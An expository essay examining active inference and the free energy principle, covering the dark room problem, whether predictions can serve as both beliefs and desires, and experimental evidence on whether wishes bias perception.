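Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), explain this by exploration instead. An agent that wants to avoid surprise over a long period needs to know its world, so it should accept some surprise now to predict better later. Such an agent minimises expected free energy, which favours policies likely to change its beliefs. Lundh quotes an illustration from Friston and colleagues, that the first thing we would do on entering a dark room is turn on the light.

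In their letter, Seth and colleagues say that this reward for information emerges naturally from the mathematics, without being added separately. But three of the four, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, had already argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which the letter cites, that the reward does not follow from minimising free energy.

Curiosity also fades once there is nothing left to learn. If the room could have any of eight equally likely layouts, turning on the light yields 2.08 units of information the first time and none the second. The world outside is much bigger and keeps changing, so it would take longer to exhaust, but people also return to things they already know. Sun and Firestone give the examples of replaying a favourite song and rereading a beloved poem. They also mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes the trip of a lifetime, with little time left to use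 anything learned from it. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry and rollercoasters in detail.

The answer also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Sun and Firestone object that "the long run" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, so almost any behaviour would fit. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, argues that an answer in the long run is no use when a lion is approaching, and that systems driven by error are not necessarily fast because they have to test and revise their hypotheses.

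Agents that minimise expected free energy can end up in something like the Homeostatic Room. In simulations by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, such agents mostly stayed beside one food source.

### Does the agent need a true model?

Baltieri and Buckley simulated an active inference agent in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (2019) and concluded that the paradox arises mainly from the traditional belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. In *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019), they recommend models that describe only how an agent's sensations and movements are related. Such a model can be rough, or even wrong about the world, as long as it leads to suitable behaviour.

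The temperature-seeking agent of Buckley and colleagues shows why accurate beliefs can be a handicap. It moved only because it falsely believed that its temperature would drift to 4. If it had known that its temperature depended only on its position, it would have correctly predicted that its temperature would stay at the starting value of 20 while it stood still. It would then have had no error to remove and no reason to move. The same would have been true anywhere on the line, so any position could have served as its dark room.

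The paradox arises because critics picture an agent that learns what the room is like and then predicts it correctly, whereas an active inference agent moves because part of its model is wrong and stays wrong. The textbook that Lundh reviews similarly argues that an agent whose model merely copied the world's dynamics would drift wherever they took it. But a model can be wrong in many ways. Buckley and colleagues chose the number 4 for their agent's model, and if they had chosen 20, the agent would have had no reason to leave. A model that doesn't have to be accurate can contain goals, but this doesn't explain where the goals come from.

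### Only the present counts

The forum post *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want To Get* argues that most of these replies overlook a mistake about time. Entering a dark room would reduce free energy in the future, but under the free energy principle, actions minimise free energy now. An agent senses its own actions as well as the outside world. At the moment of choice, it cannot change what it sees or hears, so it can affect only its sensation of the action itself. It should therefore choose the action that is most probable under its model.

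In the post's example, a dark room is on the left and a room with good food is on the right. The agent doesn't know which food it will find on the right, so it expects more surprise there. But it likes food, so its model makes going right more probable than going left. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the surprise is 0.105 for going right and 2.303 for going left. Filling the food room with random numbers would change neither figure. An agent that finds itself in the dark room leaves at once for the same reason.

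This reply breaks the link between predictability and choice, which some of the other replies fail to do. It also fits the definition of F, which depends only on present sensations. But the agent goes right because someone has given going right a probability of 0.9. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would walk into the dark room and minimise present free energy just as well. The post says that going right is more probable because the agent likes food better than darkness, so the probability reflects a preference the agent already has.

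The post partly explains where such probabilities come from. The agent treats a good future as evidence about what it is doing now. For example, someone standing in the cold may be sure of being comfortable soon. Going inside leads to comfort with probability 0.95, and staying out with probability 0.05. If both actions were equally probable initially, Bayes' rule raises the probability of going inside to 0.95. A variety of good outcomes doesn't count against an action here, because the agent adds up the probabilities of all the ways of being comfortable instead of averaging their surprise. The thousand sights that made the outdoors unattractive would together count as one good outcome.

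That is probably the neatest treatment of the dark room, but it assumes that the agent is certain of being comfortable. An agent equally certain that it would soon be in the dark would infer that it was on its way to the dark room. Standard active inference agents also don't follow the post's rule. As Torresan and colleagues explain, modellers usually set the prior over policies from expected free energy, so how predictable the future looks can affect which policy the agent chooses.

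Whichever reply one prefers, the principle of minimising surprise explains how an agent pursues the states it expects, but not which states those are. Torresan and colleagues say that modellers have to specify an agent's preferences in advance because active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do. In living things, evolution and experience can set these preferences, and Friston regards both as further cases of minimising free energy. Clark, who co-wrote two of the replies, doubts that minimising free energy accounts for every important feature of a human mind, since some may be accidents of biological and cultural history. To predict whether an animal will leave a room, a researcher has to find out what the animal's history has led it to seek.

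## Can one prediction be both a belief and a desire?

We ordinarily explain what people do by what they believe and want. Someone goes to the kitchen because they want a drink and believe there is one in the fridge. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. The Humean theory of motivation is the view that action requires both a belief and a desire.

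Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, take this view to mean that desires do not reduce to beliefs and that only desires have motivational force. "Desire" here covers much more than appetite. For example, a chess player who judges a position favourable has a desire in this sense.

Many supporters of predictive processing, the family of theories on which the brain works by predicting its input, reject the division between beliefs and desires. On their view, a thirsty person predicts having a drink, and going to the kitchen makes the prediction come true. *Hierarchical Active Inference* equates the incentive value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability. If an agent's prior makes coffee ten times as probable as tea, the value of coffee is higher by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10. The brain then needs no separate record of how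 good coffee is.

In 2013 the philosopher Andy Clark called the resulting picture of the mind a "desert landscape", in which "there are neither goals nor reward signals as such". Clark resisted this picture at the time, but Friston has been more welcoming. In a passage that Yon and colleagues quote, Friston writes that as his theory absorbs one construct after another, "the landscape of explanations becomes progressively deserted", and asks whether to celebrate this or resist it.

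### A prediction that the agent could drop

Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, doubts that predictions can motivate anyone. Kiverstein and colleagues illustrate his objection with a starving creature that predicts it will eat when it is hungry. It could remove the prediction error either by finding food or by no longer predicting that it will eat. If it cares only about prediction error, it has no reason to choose finding food, which is harder.

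The fixed priors that kept the cold animal shivering would prevent this escape, but an agent would need a great many of them. It often has to choose between several actions, and without a measure of how good each one is, it needs a prediction of what it will do in every combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether it is tired or a rival is watching, make 1,024 combinations. An agent that could weigh each circumstance and add up the results might need only ten numbers.

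Klein concludes that the existing predictive solutions are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. He also warns against counting the mechanism's simplicity in the theory's favour. Engineers can build a universal computer with very few internal states, but its inputs then need a very complicated encoding. Similarly, a brain that contains only predictions may need an enormous number of them to do what a few desires could do.

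Klein credits another worry to Wolfgang Schwartz. Many theorists hold that what we perceive is the brain's best current prediction. If so, and if people act by predicting that they have already reached their goal, they should hallucinate having reached it whenever they pursue it. The simulated agent showed a mild form of this when it believed its hand had almost reached a mug but the hand was only halfway there.

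### The contaminated water

Klein developed a different objection in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), which Junker and colleagues discuss at length. The objection starts from the philosopher David Lewis's remark that "any values can go with any credences", meaning that what someone believes does not settle what they want.

Suppose a person drinks because they predict, "When I am thirsty, I drink water." For this prediction to drive action, it must persist despite contrary evidence. Otherwise, a long period of thirst without a drink would count against it, and the person would stop looking for water just when they needed it most. But if they learn that the water is contaminated, they ought to revise the prediction at once, so it must be both unrevisable and revisable.

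A theorist could build the exception into the prediction: "When I am thirsty, I drink water, unless it is contaminated." But the list of exceptions has no obvious end. The person also shouldn't drink if the water belongs to someone who needs it more, or if a surgeon has told them to fast. Junker and colleagues find it highly implausible that anyone comes equipped with predictions this complex. A Humean can simply say that the person comes to prefer bottled water, while their other beliefs stay the same.

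This is a serious problem for a theory with only one kind of prediction, but it isn't the best example of a change in values. Both before and after the warning, the person wants to quench their thirst and stay well. The warning changes their belief about what drinking tap water will lead to. An agent that keeps its preferences separate from its forecasts can handle the case without changing its preferences.

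Suppose its preferred outcomes give a probability of 0.8 to quenching its thirst for free, 0.15 to paying for a drink, 0.04 to staying thirsty and 0.01 to falling ill. If each option has a certain outcome, its expected free energy, G, is just the surprise of that outcome under these preferences:

| Option | G before the warning | G after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Drink from the tap | 0.223 | 4.605 |
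| Buy a bottle | 1.897 | 1.897 |
| Stay thirsty | 3.219 | 3.219 |

The warning changes only the agent's prediction about the tap, and the agent buys a bottle. A clearer case of learning a value would be someone tasting an olive for the first time and finding that they like it.

### Wanting without expecting

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and the brain, objects that people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. He added this point in December 2024 to *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, a list of complaints from the previous year. Someone who buys a lottery ticket wants to win but expects to lose. Someone who expects to drink too much on an evening out, but doesn't want to, might take less cash to prevent it. If desires are predictions that people act to fulfil, the ticket holder predicts both winning and losing.

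Byrnes also distinguishes explicit predictions from implicit ones, which suggests a possible reply. A weather-forecasting computer makes explicit predictions, because its designers built it to produce a signal now that matches a different signal later. A thermostat "predicts" a steady temperature only in the sense that it switches on the heating when the room gets cold. A defender could say that the ticket holder explicitly predicts losing and implicitly predicts winning. That removes the contradiction, but it also restores the Humean division between belief and desire, because only the explicit prediction depends on the odds and only the implicit one makes anyone buy a ticket.

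Yon and colleagues point to disorders in which people's desires seem not to match their beliefs. People with a drug addiction can expect no pleasure from the drug and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. Researchers call the expected pleasure "liking" and the compulsion "wanting", and have found that the two depend on separable mechanisms. In the Goldsmiths interview *Desire, belief, and predicting with our brains*, Yon gives the example of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who flick light switches although they know it is pointless.

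The disorders are good evidence against the claim that one prediction can be both a belief and a desire, but weaker evidence against the claim that the brain uses predictions for both. Yon and colleagues themselves describe "wanting" as an expectation about one's own future actions. A defender can therefore treat liking as a prediction about how pleasant the drug will be, and wanting as a prediction about whether one will take it.

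*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) develops a theory of this kind. On this account, a desire is a prediction by the brain's reward system that something will be rewarding. The ticket holder can then predict that winning would be rewarding and also that it won't happen. The theory treats desires as predictions without treating them as forecasts of what will happen, but it relies on reward, which the desert landscape view was supposed to leave out.

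### Clark's reply

In *Beyond desire?*, Clark (2020) argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which are positioned to bring about actions. On this view, "a single construct" plays the role of both belief and desire.

These predictions are counterfactual, meaning they concern what the agent would observe if it acted, such as the sensations of drinking. Predictions on different timescales account for different desires, so wanting a drink and wanting a career can have the same basis. How strongly a desire moves someone depends on the precision of the prediction. The predictions that keep us alive are deeply ingrained and always precise, while the brain adjusts the precision of others to suit the situation.

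According to Kiverstein and colleagues, Clark also maintains that his rivals are no better at explaining why some possibilities motivate us and others don't. This is a fair point about where desires come from, since an economist who assigns a utility to coffee has not explained why anyone likes it. But separate utilities let an agent change what it wants without changing what it expects, as the lottery ticket and contaminated water examples require.

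Clark's reply also relies heavily on precision, and Junker and colleagues ask what adjusts it. If people raise the precision of whichever prediction suits their aims, the theory has explained their motivation by an inner agent with aims of its own. If instead the brain estimates precision from evidence, as the Bayesian mathematics requires, then precision tracks how reliable a prediction is, which is different from how much someone wants it to come true. Most people can predict next year's tax bill more reliably than next year's holiday, without wanting it more.

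Junker and colleagues also raise a problem about ties, though it is probably the least serious one the theory faces. In a story associated with the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey stands exactly between two equally attractive bales of hay and has no reason to choose one over the other. Junker and colleagues ask how an agent that has only predictions could choose between two that are equally precise. Some philosophers hold that people break such ties by forming an intention, which is neither a belief nor a desire. A reviewer suggested that random noise in the brain could break the tie, and Junker and colleagues reply that this denies that the options were ever equal. Their reply is weak, because two dishes can be equally appealing even if chance decides which one a diner orders.

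### Optimistic predictions and separate preferences

Junker and colleagues think both sides have been arguing about two theories as if they were one. They call the two theories optimistic predictive processing and preference predictive processing.

In the optimistic version, the agent has only predictions, weighted by precision, and acts to fulfil those that resist revision. Van de Cruys and colleagues used this version in their reply to the dark-room problem. The agent must also expect surroundings in which it can meet its needs, even when it is somewhere cold and barren. The philosopher Wanja Wiese describes action as depending on "systematic misrepresentations of the environment".

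Junker and colleagues observe that some simulations give the agent its optimism in advance. In the 2009 control problem that Friston and colleagues solved without reward, the experimenters first showed the agent only the correct sequence of movements, while it had no control over its actions. The agent therefore learned to expect success, and it reproduced the sequence once it gained control.

The preference version is planning by expected free energy, where the agent represents its preferred outcomes (C) separately from what it knows about its world (A and B). Supporters of active inference often describe C as another set of beliefs. The textbook that Lundh reviews calls this an "apparently strange move" for anyone used to separating value from belief. Junker and colleagues reply that the word "belief" is misleading here. In Bayesian statistics, a belief is just a probability distribution,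 and its direction of fit depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Similarly, a thermostat's reading and set point are both in degrees, but only the reading changes to match the room.

According to Junker and colleagues, C counts as a desire because the agent uses it to choose actions and it does not change when the agent's beliefs about its surroundings change. This allows for ordinary conflicts of motive. Someone on a diet can recognise that cake would satisfy one of their preferences and still choose the salad because they give the diet policy a higher precision. In the optimistic version, they would have to stubbornly predict that they won't eat the cake.

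### Preferring red in a blue world

Junker and colleagues illustrate the separation with an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. It explores its surroundings, finds only blue, and correctly learns to expect blue wherever it has been, but it still prefers red.

Suppose that C gives red a probability of 0.9 and blue 0.1. Every place the agent knows is certain to be blue, so each has a G of 2.303 and the agent has no reason to choose one over another. Then it discovers a door to a place it has never seen, which it thinks has a 5 per cent chance of being red. Its expected surprise there is 2.193, but looking would also yield 0.199 units of information, which lowers G to 1.99. The agent therefore goes through the door, although it expects to find blue there too.

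An agent with only one set of predictions about colour could not do this. If it revised them, it would come to expect blue and have no reason to look for red. If it didn't revise them, it would keep expecting red in places it had already found to be blue.

The separation also matters for a technical reason. In one reply to the dark room problem, planning works like perception, except that a comfortable future replaces the sensation as evidence about what the agent is doing now. Gottwald and Braun accept that this method works for a single desired outcome. When there are several, though, the agent picks a goal by how desirable it is and ignores whether the goal is reachable.

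For example, a hungry walker's desires might give a feast probability 0.9 and bread 0.1. The left-hand path leads to a feast one time in a thousand and otherwise to nothing, while the right-hand path always leads to bread. Because a feast can only come from the left-hand path and bread only from the right, treating her desires as evidence sends her left with probability 0.9, and there she will almost certainly go hungry. Expected free energy would favour the right-hand path, as long as she much prefers bread to nothing, because it compares her desires with a separate forecast of what each path offers.

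### Learning to like what is common

Separate preferences still have to be specified or learned. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference: demystified and compared*, wanted agents that could develop their own preferences, because designers don't always know which outcomes an agent should prefer and preferences can change over time. Their agents moved around a simulated frozen lake, where they could find a Frisbee or fall into a hole.

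The agents learned their preferences by counting outcomes. They started with a count of 1 for every outcome, so they had no preferences at first. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) gives the general rule, in which an agent adds a fixed amount, the learning rate, to an outcome's count each time that outcome occurs. The agent's preference for an outcome is that outcome's share of the total count. Agents can learn the likelihoods in A by the same kind of counting.

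As a result, agents come to prefer whatever they meet most often. Some of the agents on the lake became Frisbee-seeking, but others became hole-seeking. If the agent in the blue world began with counts of 9 for red and 1 for blue, and a learning rate of 1, then after seeing blue ninety times its counts would be 9 and 91. It would now prefer blue by about ten to one, although it started out preferring red by nine to one.

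Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random at first, and keeps a tally of what it eats. By chance, it eats spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. It starts to order spaghetti more, which raises that count further, until it concludes that it is the sort of creature that enjoys spaghetti.

This process can produce arbitrary preferences. Suppose there are two dishes, each with a count of 1, and the agent orders them in proportion to its counts. One plate of spaghetti raises its count to 2, so the odds of spaghetti next time are two to one. Over many meals, spaghetti's share of the orders is equally likely to settle anywhere between none and all. The agent's favourite dish depends on its luck in the first few meals, not on how the food tastes.

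People sometimes grow fond of what is familiar, so the rule may capture a small part of how tastes develop. But someone can learn from one bite that they dislike a food, and nobody needs to learn to dislike pain. By this rule, someone with chronic pain would gradually come to prefer it. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that their method can have counterintuitive consequences.

More seriously, counting undoes the separation. If the same evidence changes beliefs and preferences by the same rule, they become more alike, and the agent ends up liking what it expects. Both depend on how often the agent encounters things, though they don't become identical, because A records what to expect in each state and C records what the agent has encountered overall. Junker and colleagues conclude that preferences need their own learning rule, one that isn't Bayesian. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent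 learns from rewards, has such a rule, and they think only the wish to explain everything by Bayesian inference keeps it out of active inference. Torresan and colleagues leave learning preferences to future work, and mention counting as one possible method.

### Feelings as a guide to precision

Kiverstein and colleagues try to fill the gap in Clark's reply with affect, an organism's basic capacity to have things matter to it. Its two dimensions are valence, which is whether something feels good or bad, and arousal, which is how ready the body is to act. For example, core body temperature is normally so stable, between 36.5 and 37.5°C, that the brain treats any departure from this range as a precise error. The person feels the departure as discomfort, and correcting it takes priority over other actions.

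On this account, the body's condition largely determines which predictions should be precise, so no inner agent has to decide. But the account applies most easily to biological needs, and Kiverstein and colleagues admit that people also want things that endanger their lives, such as dangerous sports. They therefore extend first priors, the predictions that take priority over others, to include habits and skills. Someone who drinks coffee every morning predicts coffee and feels that something is wrong without it.

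Habits explain why people keep doing what they usually do, but they are less helpful in explaining why someone wants to give up smoking after twenty years, because the habit predicts another cigarette. Kiverstein and colleagues' account also relies on the organism's sense of what is good or bad for it. A state that marks things as good and moves the organism towards them is very close to what Humeans mean by a desire. The account is a plausible theory of how desires work, but it still seems to need them.

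Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, makes the stronger claim that we don't need to separate belief from desire. He defines desire as a hierarchy of inferences. The top level is "raw desire", an agent's general preference for continuing to exist as the particular agent it is. The agent also uses its feelings to infer how well things are going and, further down the hierarchy, infers how much precision to give each policy.

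One of his arguments is that the brain has no direct access to the outside world, so it can desire only its own internal states. The same reasoning would imply that nobody has beliefs about the weather, since the brain has no direct access to that either, and few people would accept this conclusion. Placing a preference at the top of the hierarchy also seems to make desire more fundamental rather than less.

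Krupnik is more persuasive when he distinguishes motivation from desire. A bacterium swims towards food without desiring it, because signals from its receptors go straight to its molecular motor, so it cannot hold back. A honeybee is able to wait, and watches another bee's dance to the end before it flies off to forage. Krupnik calls this deferred action, an action the animal may or may not go on to perform, and argues that desire belongs to creatures capable of it. People also do many things out of habit, without feeling any desire.

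He applies the idea to obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression, and concludes that people with disorders of motivation in some sense desire their symptoms, despite the suffering they cause. This conclusion fits a person's compulsion to flick a light switch, but it leaves out the person's wish to be rid of the compulsion.

### Do separate preferences save the theory?

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, offer a way to keep both the mathematics of active inference and the desires of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining actions by beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide active inference models into models of movement, which need not contain desires, and models of decisions, which do contain them. The equations of a decision model have no term labelled "desire", but Smith and colleagues identify terms for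 what the agent desires and how strongly it desires it. They demonstrate this with a simulated agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, and suggest that the models can make everyday psychology more exact by separating the drive for information from the drive for reward.

When someone reaches for a cup, any predictions that drive the reflexes are part of how they carry out the movement. Their reason for wanting the cup lies in the preferences that led them to choose to reach for it. Much of the case for replacing desires with predictions comes from models of movement, but most of the objections concern decisions.

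Smith and colleagues therefore agree with Junker and colleagues that the decision models contain desires. Junker and colleagues also ask how an agent learns these desires, and they think the answer leaves supporters of the theory with two options. Supporters can keep one kind of state and one way of learning, and accept that the theory doesn't explain all of human action, or they can explain more by adding desires that the agent learns in a different way.

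The free energy principle does not settle the question. If it described the mechanism in the brain, and that mechanism excluded desires, the desert landscape would follow. But on a weaker reading, the principle is only that anything that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it minimised free energy. An oil drop and a human being could both behave this way through very different mechanisms, and the human mechanism could include desires.

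Beliefs and preferences are both probabilities, so an agent can weigh them in a single calculation. A defender of unity can still point to this, but it shows little about what preferences are, because a simple formula turns any list of rewards into probabilities. Suppose someone values coffee at 2, tea at 1 and no drink at 0. Raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by their total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These figures aren't a forecast of what the person will drink, because they depend only on the rewards and would be the same if every café in town had run out of coffee.

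Engineers already use this conversion. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) reports that some active inference programs take their preferences from the reward functions of reinforcement learning tasks, so C is a reward function in another notation. One reason for doing this is that desired observations, such as the exact camera image a robot should see at its goal, are generally hard to match.

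Active inference works as an account of planning if it represents preferred outcomes separately from expected ones. An agent can then want what it doesn't expect, stop drinking contaminated water without forgetting that it gets thirsty, and keep looking for red in a blue world. But this means supporters should give up the claim that a single kind of state can serve as both belief and desire in decisions, even if it holds for some movements. With separate preferences and a suitable way of learning them, active inference would differ from reinforcement learning mainly in valuing information, which many reinforcement learning programs also reward.

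## What stops the agent from believing or seeing only what it wants?

A thirsty animal that predicts it will find water has a reason to search, but it may also see water where there is none. And if its actions only have to produce the right sensations, it could fool its senses without changing the world. Keeping its preferences separate from the beliefs it uses in perception prevents it from seeing what it wants to see, but the usual way of doing this doesn't prevent it from fooling its senses.

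### A goal used as a prior

Suppose that 20 per cent of the places an animal looks at contain water. It looks at one place, and what it sees is four times as likely if the place is dry as if there is water. The odds of water start at 1 to 4, and the evidence lowers them to 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06. Now suppose the animal's goal of finding water is expressed as a probability of 0.9, and the animal uses this number as its prior. The odds start at 9 to 1, and the same evidence lowers them only to 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69, so the animal concludes that there is probably water.

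Further independent looks would correct the error, but slowly:

| Looks suggesting a dry place | Belief in water, honest prior | Belief in water, goal as prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The mistake can waste a lot of effort. Suppose that 20 out of 100 places are wet, that four out of five wet places look wet and four out of five dry places look dry, and that the animal walks to any place where it thinks the chance of water is at least 50%. The honest animal visits the 32 places that look wet and finds water at 16 of them. The wishful animal visits all 100, regardless of how they look, and finds water at 20, so it makes 68 extra trips for four more drinks.

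The wishful animal would still rank uncertain places correctly, because its prior multiplies the odds of water by 36 everywhere. But it would go wrong when comparing an uncertain place with one that is certain to have water. A place that looks wet has a 0.5 chance of water, but the animal puts the chance at 0.97, which makes the place seem nearly as good as a stream it knows.

This looks like the systematic misrepresentation of the environment that Junker and colleagues attribute to Wanja Wiese, though Wiese's *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* (2017) makes a narrower argument about sensory attenuation, in which the brain underestimates how precise its senses are. Wiese counts this as a beneficial misrepresentation because it is useful in itself, works reliably and isn't a by-product of something else. By contrast, a car's convex mirror makes other cars look too far away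 only as a by-product of its wider view.

By that standard, the animal's false belief about a dry place is more like the mirror. The strong prediction of water is useful because it keeps the animal searching, and misjudging dry places is a side effect. Wiese also considers whether the prediction "my arm is moving" is a misrepresentation before the arm moves, and notes that action makes it true. The animal can't make its belief true in this way, because walking to a dry place doesn't put water there.

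### Do people see what they hope to see?

Jan Kulveit, who leads an AI alignment research group, expects human brains to make this kind of error. In a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he suggests that someone hoping to see a friend may more easily mistake other people's faces for the friend's.

In *See What You Want to See*, Balcetis and Dunning (2006) tested a similar idea with 88 students. They told the students that a computer would assign each of them either fresh orange juice or a chunky, foul-smelling green smoothie. A letter meant juice for some students, and a number meant juice for others. The computer showed a figure for 0.4 seconds that could be read as either a B or a 13, and then appeared to crash. The experimenter asked whether anything had appeared on the screen before the crash.

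Balcetis and Dunning excluded students who noticed the ambiguity, guessed the purpose, wanted the smoothie or refused to take part, which left 63. Of the 25 who hoped for a letter, 18 reported a B and none reported a 13. Of the 38 who hoped for a number, 23 reported a 13 and nine reported a B. The rest said they had seen nothing.

The students might have lied to get the juice. To check, Balcetis and Dunning showed 28 other people a clear B or a clear 13, and all of them reported it correctly. This rules out blatant lying, but people may be more willing to misreport what they saw when they are unsure of it. We would also expect this result if the goal acts as a prior. If the evidence against the desired figure is a thousand to one, a prior of 0.9 leaves a belief of only 0.009.

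Another of their experiments used a drawing that looks like either a horse or a seal. When nothing depended on the answer, about two thirds of people saw a horse. The figure was still 67 per cent among those who hoped for a horse, but it fell to 27 per cent among those who hoped for a seal. The difference came entirely from people who wanted the less obvious animal. If wishes acted as priors, hoping for a horse should also have made people more likely to see one, although groups of about 20 people are too small to give strong evidence either way.

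Balcetis and Dunning also used a hidden camera to record where 79 people first looked when they had to classify the drawing. Of those hoping for a farm animal, 63 per cent glanced first at the label "farm animal", compared with 31 per cent of those hoping for a sea creature. This is better evidence than a spoken answer, since the participants didn't know anyone was filming their eyes. But they were about to click on one of the labels, so the glance could reflect the answer they had chosen as well as what they had seen.

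The Psychologist describes a cleverer test, in which the experimenter reversed the stakes after the drawing had disappeared. Everyone who had first hoped for a farm animal still reported a horse or donkey, although they now wished for a sea creature. This is hard to explain as lying, but the evidence would be stronger if most people didn't see the horse anyway.

### Perception or report?

Psychologists have argued about such effects since 1947, when Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size. According to *Cognition does not affect perception* (Firestone and Scholl, 2015), later researchers could reproduce the effect only when people judged the coins from memory. The paper reviews the modern literature, which it puts at more than 160 papers since 1995, and concludes that none of it provides compelling evidence that desires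 or beliefs directly alter what people see.

One of Firestone and Scholl's tests is named after the painter El Greco, whose figures are oddly elongated. An eye defect that stretched everything he saw can't explain this, as people once supposed, because it would have stretched his canvas too and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that a room looks darker to people who have been thinking about their unethical actions. They asked people to match the room's brightness to patches of grey. If everything looked darker, the patches would too, and the effect should have vanished. It didn't, so it was probably an effect on judgement rather than perception. The test works for properties such as brightness and size, but it is difficult to apply to an ambiguous figure that could be a B or a 13.

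Firestone and Scholl also distinguish changing how the brain processes its input from changing the input itself. Someone who wants to see darkness can shut their eyes, but that isn't evidence for or against an effect of desire on visual processing. Eye movements are a less obvious way of changing the input. *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* (Wolf, Lappe and Riddell, 2026) reports four experiments on them.

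In the most informative experiment, 20 people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said which was faster. Half of them earned 10 cents for correctly choosing the first dot and 1 cent for correctly choosing the second, and the other half had the opposite rewards. Eye movements of this kind normally follow perceived speed, and without the rewards they agreed closely with what people reported. With the rewards, reports shifted towards the better-paid answer by 0.93 standard deviations, a large effect, while the eye movements shifted by 0.02.

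The reports need not involve any self-deception. If someone thinks either dot is equally likely to be the faster one, choosing the well-paid answer earns 5 cents on average and choosing the other earns half a cent. The well-paid answer earns more on average whenever its probability of being correct is above 1 in 11. If an agent keeps its beliefs and preferences apart, the payoffs should therefore bias its answers but not its perception, which is what Wolf and colleagues found. With so few participants, though, they can't rule out a perceptual effect of nearly half a standard deviation.

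Wanting something did affect where people looked. In another experiment, 60 people searched for digits in visual noise at two locations, one of which usually offered larger rewards. Their gaze landed slightly closer to the valuable location. They also detected digits there a little better (by 0.22 standard deviations, which was borderline significant), but the difference fell to 0.01 once Wolf and colleagues accounted for where people were looking.

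Some researchers think gaze may also explain the results with ambiguous figures. When 16 people watched such figures, their gaze tended to move shortly before the figure seemed to change. When 24 others had to look at a particular part of a figure, what they saw shifted accordingly, by 0.84 standard deviations across four figures.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't yet account for the original experiments. Neither gaze experiment offered a reward for seeing one thing rather than another, and the effect of forced gaze was not significant for the horse and seal drawing. Balcetis and Dunning showed the B and 13 figure, which was only an inch high, for less than half a second, so people had little opportunity to look around it.

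Researchers still disagree about whether desire affects perception directly. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* reviews evidence that motivation biases both perception and action, through different brain systems. Wolf and colleagues observe that gaze and responses can also change activity in brain areas linked with motivated perception. Desire clearly affects what people look at and what they report, and it may have a small direct effect on perception. There is little sign of the large, general bias that would result if the brain used its goals as perceptual priors.

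### Are human biases wishes in disguise?

Kulveit told Filan that the design of the brain makes it hard for people to distinguish what they wish for from what they expect, and that this could explain many of the biases psychologists have catalogued. For example, it could explain why people underestimate how long their own projects will take.

But people also mistakenly believe things they don't want to be true. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) cites research on American partisans, who overestimated the hostility they would meet from their own side for voicing dissent by about 0.87 standard deviations on average. Few people want hostility from their friends. If we explained this fear as serving a deeper wish to belong, almost any error could count as a wish.

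Hyland and Albarracin treat a change of mind as a decision that weighs how useful a belief is against a penalty for moving to it from the current one, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A belief may be useful because it is true, comforting or shared by one's friends. In their simulations, agents of this kind showed confirmation bias, and groups of them became polarised. The penalty also gives people a reason to keep beliefs they don't enjoy, which wishful thinking doesn't explain.

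A single judgement can't always show whether an agent is weighing the usefulness of its beliefs or has a fixed prior. If it is weighing usefulness in a simple trade-off, adding a value of u to believing in water multiplies the odds of water by e to the power of u. If u is 3.58, the odds rise by a factor of 36, and the animal's belief is again 0.69 instead of 0.06. But if mistakes become more harmful, an agent that weighs usefulness should become more accurate, while a fixed prior would distort perception just as much as before.

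Kulveit's suggestion is therefore reasonable for some optimistic errors but too simple as a general theory of bias.

### The picture of the cup

An agent can also believe exactly what its senses support and still go wrong, if it has arranged for its senses to mislead it. Filan gave Kulveit an example. Someone predicts that they will be holding a cup. The cup is in front of them, next to a picture of their hand holding it. Filan asked why they don't remove the prediction error by looking at the picture.

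The question is fair because free energy depends on sensations, beliefs and the model, and the formula has no term for the cup itself. If two situations produce the same sensations, an agent with the same beliefs has the same free energy in both.

Kulveit answered that such pictures are rare, and that a static one wouldn't fit the person's model of the world. He agreed that a better fake could succeed, and mentioned the rubber hand illusion. In it, an experimenter strokes a fake hand and the person's hidden real one at the same time. Wiese explains the illusion by an assumption that simultaneous events have a common cause. On that assumption, the felt and seen strokes must be in the same place, and vision determines where because it is the more precise sense. Kulveit added that people react to an attack on the rubber hand much as they would to an attack on their own.

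Filan replied that they still react by moving their muscles rather than by looking at a different hand. This is a good reply. The illusion shows that the brain accepts a fake when the senses agree, but the experimenter sets up the fake, so the illusion doesn't explain why people so rarely set one up for themselves.

The reflex account of movement is part of the explanation. A picture can't change the length of a muscle, so it is no substitute once someone has started reaching for the cup. But someone who is still deciding whether to reach or to turn their head could prefer the picture.

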